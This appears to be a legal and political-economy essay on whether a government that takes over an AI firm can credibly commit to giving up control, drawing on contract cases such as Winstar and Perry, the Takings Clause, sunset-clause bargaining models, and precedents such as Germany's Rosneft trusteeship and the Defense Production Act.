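The government's main defense in *Winstar* was the unmistakability doctrine. Courts assume that a government keeps its sovereign powers, such as the power to tax, unless it gives one up in unmistakable terms. For example, the Court let an Indian tribe that had leased out oil and gas rights later tax the oil companies' production, because it would not infer a tax exemption from leases that did not mention taxes.

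Souter decided that the doctrine did not apply to the thrifts' contracts, because paying damages would not stop the government from regulating. It would apply if a company that had been promised a tax exemption sued for a refund, because the refund would cancel the tax, but it would not apply to a contract to buy food for the army. Justice Scalia and two others thought the doctrine did apply, but that the regulators' promise was clear enough to satisfy it without a second promise not to go back on the first.

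A lawyer drafting an exit agreement for an AI firm would want to satisfy both groups of justices. If the agreement said only "The government will give up control by June 30, 2030," the government could argue that no official can sign away emergency powers. A promise to pay is much closer to the insurance that Souter described: "If the government still has control after June 30, 2030, for any reason, including a change in the law, it will pay the owners the following sum." The safest agreement would contain both sentences and define control broadly enough to include giving the firm orders and keeping copies of the model weights.

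A clause that reserves the government's right to change the terms can defeat the claim. In another thrift case that Souter mentions, a lower court found that the government had expressly reserved the right to change the capital rules without owing anything. Commerce's deal with Intel has a similar clause, which lets the department amend the terms on its own to comply with later federal law. An exit date in a contract like that would give the owners very little protection.

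The official who signs must also have the authority to make the promise. In *Winstar* this was easy to show, because Congress had given the insurer power to make contracts and to guarantee buyers against losses from a merger. A government takeover of an AI firm might begin without a law granting such authority, since most federal agencies have no clear authority to own shares. According to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026), the administration would probably need Congress's approval to hold shares in AI firms, or have to use a government-affiliated body. If a court decided that a cabinet secretary had no power to acquire the shares, it might also find that the secretary had no power to promise to return them.

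The credibility of an exit agreement also depends on who the other party is. The parties to the thrift agreements could change them by written consent, which is normal. But if the government signs an exit agreement with the AI firm and then appoints the firm's directors, it controls both parties. The directors could then agree to a five-year extension without anyone breaching the agreement. The former shareholders should therefore hold the contractual right themselves.

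### When a general law excuses the breach

A government that breaks a clear promise can still plead the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it does not owe damages if its own "public and general" act obstructed performance of the contract. In the standard case, decided in 1925, a man named Horowitz bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it by a certain time. The federal railroad authority then placed an embargo on silk freight, and the price of silk fell before the shipment arrived. Horowitz lost because the embargo applied to silk shipments generally and a private seller would also have had an excuse.

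The doctrine did not excuse the government in *Winstar*. Souter wrote that a law is not public and general in this sense if a substantial part of its effect is to release the government from its own contracts. Only two other justices joined him on this, but Scalia's group also refused to let the government use the doctrine to cancel the essential bargain. Souter added, with O'Connor also joining, that a private party can plead impossibility only if both sides assumed the obstacle would not arise. The thrift industry expected the capital rules to change, since they had changed repeatedly, and the contracts existed to deal with that risk.

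In a new AI crisis, a government that wanted to keep control would have a good reason to write its law in general terms. It could ban every transfer of control over powerful models for two years instead of canceling its exit agreement with one lab. There are only a few leading AI developers, so if the government already controlled most of them, the ban would mainly affect its own promises, as the 1989 law did, even though it would look like the silk embargo. If the government controlled only one lab out of eight, its defense would be stronger. The owners can reduce the risk by having the contract name new emergencies and new laws as events for which the government will pay.

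### A broken promise that cost nothing

A party that proves the government breached a contract may still recover no money. In 1918 the United States sold war bonds that promised repayment in gold coin "of the present standard of value", which protected lenders against a fall in the dollar. In June 1933, during the Depression, Congress declared such clauses against public policy and let debtors pay in ordinary currency, dollar for dollar. The government then reduced the gold content of the dollar from 25.8 grains to about 15.24.

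A man named Perry owned one of the bonds, with a face value of $10,000. He asked for gold or its equivalent, $16,931.25 in the new dollars, but the Treasury offered $10,000. In the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Perry v. United States*, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress had exceeded its power. He reasoned that if Congress could ignore its promise whenever it was inconvenient, the government's credit would be an "illusory pledge". Perry still received only the face value.

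Hughes reasoned that damages compensate for an actual loss, and that Perry had not shown one. The government had already withdrawn gold coin from circulation, restricted its export and ended the free domestic market for it. If Perry had received gold coins, he could lawfully have used them only as money, at the same value as any other dollars. He had not shown that $10,000 bought less than before, so an extra $6,931.25 would have enriched him unjustly.

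Justice Harlan Stone agreed with the result but thought it pointless to assure Perry of an "inviolable right" while denying him any remedy. Justice McReynolds wrote for the four dissenters in *Gold Clause Cases* that the decisions would lead to confiscation and the "repudiation of national obligations".

In *Perry*, the government's other laws reduced the damages, which should worry the owners of an AI firm. Suppose the government stays past its exit date and has meanwhile banned private companies from selling access to the firm's best model. It could argue that the owners have lost little, since they could not lawfully have earned anything from the model even if they had got it back. A court might well refuse to extend the reasoning to a company, because *Perry* concerned money, over which Congress has special powers. Still, the owners would be wise to have the contract state that a court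 valuing their loss should ignore any restrictions imposed after the takeover.

### A right to money instead of a right to the firm

The remedy in all these cases is money. The Tucker Act lets people sue the United States for damages over a broken contract, and Souter's opinion in *Winstar* rests on the difference between paying damages and blocking a law. He quotes an earlier ruling that the government cannot make a binding contract not to use a sovereign power, but can agree to pay the other side's added costs if it uses that power. If the government broke a promise to give up control of an AI lab, a court would therefore be unlikely to order its officials out, and they could stay as long as the government was willing to pay damages.

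In the terms of the earlier example, a contract raises c, the cost of breaking the promise, by the amount the government expects to pay. That may be much less than the owners lose. Congress broke its promise to the thrifts in 1989. When the Supreme Court ruled in July 1996, the president who had signed the law was out of office and no court had yet decided how much the government owed. If an administration sees a 60 percent chance of losing a $10 billion case, and gives a payment seven years away half the weight of a payment today, it would count the cost as only $3 billion.

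The amount for an AI firm would be very hard to settle. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced stock offerings at valuations of a trillion dollars. Schneier and Sanders think the companies may never earn a lasting profit, in which case the shares could be worth very little. A government lawyer could cite respectable experts to argue for a low figure against owners who could point to a recent, much higher market price.

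The takeover itself makes it harder to measure how much a late exit cost the owners. Once the government controls the firm, its shares may stop trading, which would leave no market price on the promised exit date. If the government leaves a year late and the firm has lost half its value, the owners will blame the officials who ran it. The government will say that rivals caught up, which might have happened anyway. A court would have to estimate what the firm would have been worth if it had spent that year under private control.

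The parties could avoid some of this by agreeing on the payment beforehand. For example, the government might owe 5 percent of the firm's agreed value per year, charged for each day it stays too long. At OpenAI's mid-2026 valuation of about $850 billion, that is $42.5 billion a year, or about $116 million a day. American courts generally enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a punishment, so the owners could not just set a figure high enough to force any government out. A government might also think it worth paying $116 million a day to keep a model it believed could help someone start an epidemic.

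### When the government takes property

Owners without a contract may still have a claim under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". The clause therefore protects the owners' wealth but does not by itself make the government give up control of their firms.

The law professor Ilya Somin applied the Takings Clause to AI firms in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (June 2026). He was responding to Senator Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50 percent tax on companies, payable in stock. The bill that followed covers companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Somin argues that stock is private property and that taking half of it is still a taking. The Supreme Court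 once found a taking where New York required a building owner to give up a small part of the roof for a cable box. In Somin's view, calling the transfer a tax makes no difference, because otherwise the government could take a house by calling it a tax payable in land. He adds that Sanders wants control of the companies, and that controlling how property is used is a central part of owning it.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose work on an equity tax preceded Sanders's bill, disagree. They cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The Court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think shares are too. Under their plan, a company would issue new shares to a public fund. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent a smaller part of the company.

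The oyster case supports the idea that a tax need not be in cash, but it gives weaker support for a tax that brings board seats and half the votes, because taking shells gives the state no say in how the oyster packer runs its business. If a court accepted the argument, a government could take a large part of an AI firm and owe the owners no compensation. The owners would then depend entirely on whatever exit promise came with the tax.

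Governments can also get shares by pressuring a company. Somin mentions regulatory threats, subsidies and export taxes, and thinks that deals made this way are open to legal objections but less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation. An owner who signed such a deal would have to show that the consent was not genuine. Bearer-Friend and Polcz dislike these deals because this administration or the next could unwind them without consulting the public. That is an advantage for someone hoping for an exit, but officials could also reacquire the stake through another private agreement.

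How much the Takings Clause helps the firm's original owners on the exit date depends on who owns the shares by then. If the government bought them at the takeover for a fair price, the original owners have already been compensated. They have only a promise that they can buy the firm back, and would normally have to sue over the contract rather than claim a taking. The government's lawyers argued in *Perry* that "to frustrate a contract is not to appropriate it". If the owners kept their shares and the government took over only the votes or the running of the firm, they have a better claim, because the government deprives them of the use of their own property for each further month it stays in control.

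Musser (2026) warns in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that rules forcing developers to disclose trade secrets to the public could violate the Constitution. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. If a government returned an AI firm's shares but published its model weights, which are also trade secrets, the owners could make a similar complaint. They would have a harder time if the government quietly kept a copy, because the weights would still be secret and the loss would be difficult to prove.

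### Foreign investors and treaties

Some of the money in American AI labs comes from abroad, and foreign investors may have a legal remedy that Americans lack. Under many investment treaties, an investor from one country can bring a claim against the other country's government before an international tribunal, for example if that government takes property without compensation. A later Congress can override a treaty within American law, but the United States still owes the other country what it agreed to. Treaties also often keep protecting existing investments for years after a government withdraws, so in this respect they bind a successor more firmly than statutes do.

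This protection does not cover all foreign investors. Japan and the United Arab Emirates are among the countries that matter most, and neither has an investment treaty with the United States that would let its investors bring these claims. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, is Japanese, and MGX, another OpenAI investor, belongs to Abu Dhabi. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, which has invested in Anthropic, is in a better position because Singapore's trade agreement with the United States provides for such claims.

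Even an investor protected by a treaty could lose a claim against the government. Recent American treaties usually allow each government to take measures that it considers necessary for its essential security. The words "it considers" leave much of the judgment to the government, and an emergency takeover of an AI lab would be a very clear case for invoking them. If the investor won anyway, the standard American terms would let the government pay damages instead of returning the property.

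An investor from a country without a treaty might hold its shares through a company in a country that has one. Tribunals tend to reject claims from investors who move their shares once a dispute is foreseeable, so the investor would have to move them well before the emergency. It may already be too late, because politicians are now proposing to take shares in AI firms.

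## How an expiry date changes the later decision

A later Congress can pass a new law to replace an exit date, but the date determines what happens if Congress does nothing. Political scientists call this default outcome the reversion point.

Suppose Congress gives the president control of an AI firm under a law with no end date. Ending that control takes a second law, which needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. A president who wants to keep control therefore needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. If the first law expires after two years, the president needs a second law to keep control, and a majority in either house can end the takeover by refusing to pass one. Elbridge Gerry made this argument during a debate on import duties in the First Congress, warning that without an end date the president or a single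 house could block repeal (Gersen, *Temporary Legislation*, 2007).

A legal power can expire without anyone acting, but someone has to sell the government's shares. If the law tells an agency to sell by a certain date and the agency doesn't, the government still owns the shares, so inaction leaves it in control. Senator Husted's INVEST Act has this weakness. A stronger rule would end the government's votes and vetoes on that date even if it had not yet found a buyer.

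### A bargain between Congress and the president

The standard theory of defaults comes from research on local budget votes. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed votes in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and residents can only accept it or reject it in favor of a fallback budget set by law. The official wants to spend as much as possible, and voters accept anything they like at least as well as the fallback, so a worse fallback lets the official get a larger budget approved. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and voters approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in bad shape.

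The same reasoning applies to a takeover. Suppose control is measured from 0 (none) to 10 (full). The median member of Congress, who has as many colleagues wanting more control as wanting less, wants 3, which might mean safety tests and a veto over the most dangerous releases. The president wants 8. Both prefer outcomes closer to what they want, and accept an offer only if they like it at least as much as the default.

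If a permanent law sets control at 10, that is only 2 points from the president's ideal of 8, so the president will refuse anything below 6. If Congress makes the offer, it can get 6 at best. If the president makes the offer, the result is 8, because Congress prefers 8 to 10.

If control expires, it falls to 0, which is 8 points from the president's ideal. The president will then accept almost any offer, so Congress can propose its own ideal of 3 and get it. If the president makes the offer, Congress will accept any level up to 6, because 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is.

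| Default | Congress proposes | President proposes | Crisis, Congress proposes | Crisis, president proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (permanent law) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0 (full expiry) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 (a little control remains) | 3 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 (other emergency powers remain) | 4 | 4 | 9 | 8 |

An expiry date reduces government control by 3 points if Congress proposes and by 2 if the president does. The government still keeps some control in both cases, because the median member of Congress wants some and will vote for it. A default of 0 leads to an exit only if Congress wants one.

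In the crisis columns, a new danger has moved the median member from 3 to 9. The outcome is then 9 or 8, whatever the default is. Congress now much prefers the president's 8 to 0, so the threat of expiry gives it no reason to hold out. An expiry date protects the owners from a president who wants to keep control against the wishes of Congress, but not if both want to keep it.

Who makes the offer matters about as much as the default. Congress formally writes the bill and the president signs or vetoes it, which suggests using the Congress columns. But the administration could in effect make the offer, because it would know far more than Congress about the firm's AI systems and could send over a finished renewal bill a week before the deadline, leaving Congress little time to write anything else. A law could guard against this by requiring the administration to make its case for renewal several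 months early.

### When expiry to zero helps the president

Romer and Rosenthal warned that sunset laws can backfire. In the 1970s Congress was considering bills to cut waste by making federal programs expire every five years unless it renewed them. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that if most legislators could not bear to lose a program, the agency running it could ask for more money, because the program's funding would fall to zero without renewal. They thought this especially likely when another crisis distracted the committees that were supposed to review the program.

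In the third row of the table, the law ends most of the takeover but leaves control at 2, perhaps by keeping a duty to report safety tests, so Congress has less to fear from refusing a renewal. A president who makes the offer then gets only 4, compared with 6 under full expiry. Owners who insist on a complete end to control may therefore face more government control later.

So far, 0 has represented an orderly exit. Suppose instead that the government's guards would leave at midnight and nobody has settled who will hold the model weights. If Congress dislikes that disorder as much as it would dislike 2 extra points of distance, it will accept anything up to 8, and the president gets as much as under the permanent law. An administration that wants to stay could cause this disorder by making no plans to leave. A handover plan, with a new board chosen and the security staff already hired, is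 therefore part of what makes the expiry date effective.

The default may also be above 0. If other emergency laws still let the president keep control at 4 after the takeover law expired, Congress could not get below 4, even if it made the offer itself. An exit clause that leaves those laws in place would therefore have less effect than it appears to.

### Bargaining more than once

Under a permanent law, whatever the two sides agree on today becomes the default for their next negotiation. *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) examines how this affects people who think ahead. In its model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies as circumstances change, and the existing policy stays unless both agree to switch.

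Congress and the president each have a reason to oppose a policy that would be right for the moment. Congress might want the government to control an AI firm during an emergency but refuse to authorize it, because the president could later veto a bill to end that control. A president who no longer needs control might keep it anyway, because Congress might not grant it again. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) attributes this problem to different legislators having the deciding vote on introducing a measure and on repealing it.

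Dziuda and Loeper prove that the players disagree more often when past agreements affect the default than when they don't. Sufficiently patient players may never agree, even if they want nearly the same things. In an earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) give an example in which both players prefer the same policy on average, one of them only barely. Their real preferences differ 34 percent of the time, but they vote differently 77 percent of the time.

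If the default stays the same whatever the players last agreed, they have no reason for this caution. An automatic sunset clause has almost exactly that effect. With one in place, a president would no longer keep control of an AI firm just to avoid having to ask for it again, which makes a promise to leave by a set date easier to keep. But the clause may also weaken a promise to stay out, because Congress would be readier to grant control in the next emergency if it knew that the new grant would lapse too.

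In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) model two parties that divide a fixed budget in each period between a public good and payments to themselves. They compare lasting programs, where spending on the public good continues until the parties agree to change it, with expiring ones, where it falls to zero unless they renew it. Lasting programs lead to more spending on the public good. At the outset, both parties can expect to be better off with lasting programs if they are patient, power changes hands often and their preferences are not too far apart. In a follow-up, *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, Bowen and colleagues show that relying only on lasting programs or only on expiring ones is usually inefficient. Sunset provisions or programs whose terms change with circumstances can supply the missing flexibility.

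American parties are far apart, so the conditions that favor lasting programs probably don't hold for a takeover. But some of the assumptions behind the case for expiry fail too. Dziuda and Loeper consider only two policies, while a government can give up its shares in an AI firm and keep a veto, which leaves more room for compromise. They also assume that every policy change automatically carries a sunset clause. Congress has no such rule, so it could put an end date in the first takeover law and leave it out of the second.

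The most damaging assumption is that today's policy has no effect on what Congress and the president will want later. When the expiry date arrived, the legal default would be no government control, but two years of control over an AI firm would have changed what they want. The military might have come to depend on the firm's models, and the officials who run the firm would have jobs to protect.

### The pull of what is familiar

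People in these bargaining models can be rational and still care about the default, because it is what they will get if they fail to agree. That is their only reason to care about it. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser described a different effect in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). In their experiments, people chose an option more often when the question presented it as the existing arrangement, even though the choices were the same.

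An expiry date makes private ownership the legal default, but after three years of government control, everyone is used to that control. A legislator with the status quo bias that Samuelson and Zeckhauser found would see renewal as continuing the current arrangement and expiry as a change. In the example, if that attachment is worth 2 points to the median member, Congress will renew control at 8, just as it would if it feared a disorderly exit. Short terms may help, because people have less time to get used to each one.

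### Who may renew

The expiry date hardly matters if the president alone can renew, because the president gets 8 every time, whatever Congress wants. The signature is public, so voters can at least object. Article 16 of the French constitution is an even weaker limit, since it lets the president decide how long an emergency lasts.

Giving the decision to a legislature helps only if the legislature wants something different from the executive. In a parliamentary system, the governing party usually has the votes to renew its own powers. Israeli law limits a state of emergency to one year but allows endless renewal by simple majority, and when Ackerman (2004) wrote *The Emergency Constitution*, the country had been in one since its founding. In the United States, the two houses and the president are three separate obstacles to renewal, but much smaller ones if one party controls all three.

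Ackerman, writing about the detention of terrorism suspects, proposed making each renewal of emergency powers harder than the one before. The executive could act alone for one week, or at most two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent of the vote, the two after that 70 percent, and any further extension 80 percent. Within about eight months, 21 senators could therefore end the emergency by voting against an extension.

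For a takeover, suppose members' preferred levels of control are spread evenly from 0 to 6, so the median is still 3. When control expires, it falls to 0 and the president proposes a new level. With a simple majority, the president can get as much as 6. If approval requires 60 percent, the proposal must also satisfy members who want only 2.4, so the most the president can get is 4.8. That maximum falls to 3.6 at 70 percent and 2.4 at 80 percent, even though members' preferences stay the same.

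The rule would also change how people behave before the votes. Ackerman expects presidents to use the powers more cautiously from the start if they will soon need 70 or 80 percent of the vote to keep them. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it at first, when it would pass anyway, and later refuse on the grounds that they have already supported the president twice. The majority party also finds it harder to campaign as the nation's savior if the emergency depends on the minority's votes.

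In a grave enough crisis, even an 80 percent requirement wouldn't stop the president, who can get control of 8 whenever four-fifths of the members want control of at least 4. Ackerman accepts that repeated and devastating attacks could produce such majorities. An AI system that had helped someone start an epidemic might produce them too. Requiring larger majorities over time is much better at ending a takeover that has become controversial than one that nearly everyone supports.

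They also give a small minority a great deal of power. The owners of an AI firm would have to persuade only 21 senators instead of 51, and they could afford to lobby all of them. If the firm's newest model were dangerous, those 21 senators could force the government out too early. Two-month terms would also be too short for running a company, because nobody can recruit engineers or plan a data center two months at a time. A version for AI firms might use one-year terms.

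A later Congress could repeal the 80 percent requirement by simple majority and extend the takeover in the same bill, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The Senate filibuster has long worked like Ackerman's 60 percent step, because it lets 41 senators block most bills, but the Senate can change it by majority vote.

*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule 2006) objects that Ackerman's diagnosis of the problem rules out his solution. If frightened politicians grab more power than they need, they seem unlikely to adopt a rule that takes it away, or to leave the rule alone once it limits them. The objection is weaker against a rule that Congress adopts in a calm year, though Congress would still have to keep that rule during the next panic.

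Ackerman himself points out that rising majorities also give the executive more reason to hide its mistakes, because each vote is harder to win than the last. He would therefore give the political minority control over information about the emergency. With an AI firm, the minority would also need its own experts to understand that information.

### When renewal becomes routine

If the law giving the government control comes up for renewal every year, and each expiry ends control with probability *q*, control lasts 1/*q* years on average, including the first. The owners would wait an average of two years to regain control if *q* is 0.5, four years if it is 0.25, and ten years if it is 0.1, meaning Congress renews the law nine times out of ten.

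This assumes that *q* stays the same, but *q* may well fall, because each renewal makes the next one look more ordinary and gives the government more time to grow dependent on the firm.

| Chance that each expiry ends control | Control lasts past 1st expiry | Past 5th | Past 10th | Expected number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 every time | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on | 50% | 17% | 9% | Infinite |
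| 1/2, then 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on | 50% | 30% | 29% | Infinite |

All three cases look the same at the first expiry. In the second, control is certain to end eventually, but very long takeovers are common enough that the average length is infinite. In the third, where the chance of control ending halves at each expiry, control has a 29 percent chance of never ending. No real government lasts forever, so "infinite" should not be taken literally, but the owners' best chance of getting the firm back is at the first few expiries.

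Ackerman's rule works in the other direction. If rising majorities lifted *q* from 0.2 at the first expiry to 0.4 at the second, 0.6 at the third and 0.8 after that, the expected number of terms would be about 2.5, compared with 5 if *q* stayed at 0.2.

Owners who are unsure of *q* will underestimate how long a takeover will last on average if they use the average *q*. Suppose that half of all takeovers have a *q* of 0.5 and the other half a *q* of 0.1. The average *q* of 0.3 implies a little over three terms, but the expected length is six, because takeovers with a *q* of 0.1 last ten terms on average. Takeovers with a higher *q* also tend to end sooner, so renewals will seem to become more automatic over time even if *q* never changes in any single case. Frequent renewal of long-running takeovers is therefore weak evidence that legislators have stopped paying attention.

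In Gersen's examples, mostly from tax and environmental law, neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm. *New Research*, a summary of a study of sunset laws published by the Cicero Institute, an advocacy group, concludes that a sunset clause is not enough without a credible threat of expiry and a legislature able to carry out a real review. Few legislatures could now review a leading AI lab without relying on the lab or on the officials running it.

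### An easier law to pass

An expiry date may also make the initial takeover more likely. Gersen argues that temporary laws almost certainly take less effort to pass than permanent ones, since opponents have less to lose. If an opponent counts each year of government control as a loss of 1, and gives each later year 90 percent of the weight of the year before, a permanent takeover is a loss of 10 and a three-year takeover is a loss of 2.71. Many legislators who would fight a permanent takeover might let a three-year one pass.

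If the takeover really ended after three years, legislators would be right to vote as though the loss were 2.71. But if Congress will renew it each time with a probability of 90 percent, the expected loss is about 7.9, much closer to the 10 for a permanent takeover. The danger is that legislators will ignore the likely renewals and still vote as though the loss were 2.71.

Whether expiry leads to more government control overall depends on how much it raises the chance that a takeover bill passes and how much it shortens the control that follows. Suppose a permanent bill has a 20 percent chance of passing and would last 20 years, for an expected 4 years of control. A version with one-year terms has a 50 percent chance of passing. If each expiry has a 0.25 probability of ending control, the expected total is 2 years, so the owners are better off with the expiring bill. If the probability is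 0.1, the expected total is 5 years, and they are worse off. The two bills lead to the same expected total at a probability of 0.125, which means control is renewed in seven of every eight votes.

Gersen nevertheless favors temporary laws for newly recognized risks. People tend to overestimate new and vivid dangers, and politicians often give in to pressure to act. A temporary law lets them act without making the overreaction permanent. Kysar (2011) disputes the general claim that sunset provisions give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen's view seems to fit an AI emergency better than most cases, because a year of tests could show whether a model was as dangerous as officials had feared.

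Gersen also thinks that repeated votes encourage honesty, since legislators can punish a lobbyist who misled them the last time. The same could apply to the officials who run an AI firm. If they warn of a catastrophe to win one renewal, then before the next vote Congress can compare the warning with what happened, provided the officials let it see the evidence.

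## What happened when temporary powers and stakes reached their end dates

No government has yet taken over an AI firm and then reached the date it promised to leave. The evidence about end dates therefore comes from other industries and from emergency laws. In those cases, whether a power or stake ended on its set date depended heavily on who could change that date.

### Emergencies that presidents renew

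In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that the United States was legally in four states of emergency. President Franklin Roosevelt had declared the oldest in 1933 to deal with a banking panic, and no later president had ended it. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop this from happening again. Under the act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress could also end one early by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president.

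Congress lost that second power because of an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and after an immigration judge allowed him to remain, the House of Representatives voted on its own to overrule the judge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Concurrent resolutions don't go to the president, so in 1985 Congress replaced them in the act with joint resolutions, which the president can veto. Since then, ending an emergency against the president's wishes has required a two-thirds vote in both houses.

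Congress first passed such a resolution in 2019, to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border. The Senate voted 59 to 41 and the House 245 to 182. Trump vetoed it, and the House tried to override him but got 248 votes, 38 short of two-thirds. A second attempt that fall failed too. In 2023 a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency became law, but President Biden signed it, and he had planned to end the emergency a month later anyway.

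The act also tries to guarantee a vote on these resolutions by setting deadlines in calendar days. In March 2025 the House majority got around the deadlines for the emergency behind new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China by adopting a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days. An exit law for AI firms that relied on a guaranteed vote in Congress would have the same weakness, because each house controls its own procedure.

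More than 40 national emergencies were in force in 2025. The oldest began in November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government assets ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. By November 2025, presidents of both parties had renewed that emergency 46 times.

Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreigners, and letting one lapse would release frozen assets, so the many renewals don't prove that presidents never give up power. Presidents have ended dozens of emergencies once the sanctions had served their purpose, but the annual deadline had little effect on when they did so. To renew an emergency, a president publishes a short notice in the Federal Register and does not have to prove to anyone that the emergency continues.

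### Six months at a time in Germany

A German case is closer to a takeover of an AI firm, because the government took over the management of companies and left the shares with their owner. On September 16, 2022, nearly seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany put two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft under trusteeship. The subsidiaries hold stakes in three refineries and account for about 12 percent of Germany's refining capacity. Rosneft lost the right to manage the subsidiaries, and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates energy networks, became their trustee.

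The law allowed a six-month trusteeship. OSW's *Germany* (2025), an analysis from a research center in Warsaw, explains that the government could then extend it repeatedly, by six months each time, if energy security required it. The economics ministry made that decision without a vote in parliament.

| Decision | Control to last until |
|---|---|
| September 2022 (takeover) | March 2023 |
| March 2023 | September 2023 |
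| September 2023 | March 10, 2024 |
| March 2024 | September 10, 2024 |
| September 2024 | March 10, 2025 |
| March 2025 | September 10, 2025 |
| September 2025 | March 10, 2026 |
| February 27, 2026 | No date; tied to EU sanctions on Russia |

Germany renewed its control of Rosneft's German units for the fourth time to keep the refinery running and give Rosneft a chance to find a buyer, possibly Qatar, according to *Germany extends control over Rosneft's German units until March 2025* (Rani, 2024). The sale that would have ended the government's control had thus become a reason to extend it. No sale followed, and the ministry renewed twice more. Rosneft had also gone to court, and Interfax (2026) reports that it lost.

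The six-month limit ended in February 2026 in a way the owner would not have wanted. The United States had put sanctions on Russian oil companies in October 2025 but exempted the German subsidiaries until April 29, 2026. Kędzierski (2026), in *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft’s German assets from US sanctions*, describes how, as that date approached, some contractors reportedly refused to sign agreements that ran past April, for fear of American penalties. The refinery at Schwedt, which also supplies western Poland, might have become insolvent.

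Washington reportedly assured German officials that open-ended state control would be enough for an open-ended exemption. The German parliament passed the necessary law in about a month. On February 27 the government placed the trusteeship under the new law, which requires no renewals, and on March 5 the United States exempted the subsidiaries indefinitely.

Here the pressure for longer control came from outside the ministry, from suppliers, customers and a foreign government that wanted to know who would be in charge in a year. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* mentions a "Letter of Comfort" that the agency wrote to calm business partners, banks and customers. Companies that sell chips or rent data centers to an AI firm under temporary control would need similar reassurance. If they worry about what will happen after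 the control expires, they may ask the government to stay.

The new trusteeship can still end, because it depends on EU sanctions. The EU has usually renewed its main economic sanctions on Russia for six months at a time, and every member government has to agree. A single foreign government could therefore remove the legal basis for Germany's control by blocking a renewal, and the owner might see a better chance in that than in a decision by the German ministry every six months. Germany could, however, pass another law. As of March 2026, Rosneft still owned the companies, and the German government preferred a voluntary sale because nationalizing them might provoke Russian retaliation and claims for compensation.

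### The Defense Production Act

Congress has renewed a power to direct companies far more often than any other legislature. It passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 with a sunset clause, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since then. In the past 40 years the act has lapsed at least twice, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025, for a total of about one year.

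The act's early history offers more hope that a government will give up temporary powers. Congress let four of the original seven parts expire in 1953. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, those four covered the requisition of property, wage and price ceilings, labor disputes, and consumer and real estate loans. The requisition power, the closest thing in the original act to a takeover power, lasted less than three years. But Congress and President Eisenhower both wanted it to end. The Korean War was nearly over, and Eisenhower, who had taken office that January with a Congress of his own party, had already begun lifting price controls.

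The powers that survived 1953 have lasted much longer. They let the president put government orders ahead of others, finance production and get information from businesses. Four sections of the act have no expiry date, including the one that lets the president block foreign purchases of American companies.

Companies remained subject to federal orders during both of the recent lapses. The first began in October 1990, while American troops were gathering in Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that used other laws, including the Selective Service Act, to keep giving military contracts priority. The default in the voting model, meaning the federal control that remained after a lapse, was therefore well above zero.

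The act lapsed on September 30, 2025, because Congress could not agree on a budget, which had nothing to do with the act's merits. The government shut down the next day. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025), the law that reopened the government, signed by the president on November 12, also revived the act. The new expiry date was January 30, 2026, which the annual defense bill then moved to September 30, 2026.

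Congress extended the Defense Production Act again before that date arrived. The extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), is a single sentence that replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". It appears between extensions of a food aid program and of fees on toxic chemicals. The Senate passed the package by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The package also funded the government, so members who wanted to vote against the act would have had to vote against that funding too.

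The act is therefore due to expire on December 11, 2026. In late November, lawmakers were discussing another stopgap spending bill to follow the current one (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). That bill would be the obvious place for another extension.

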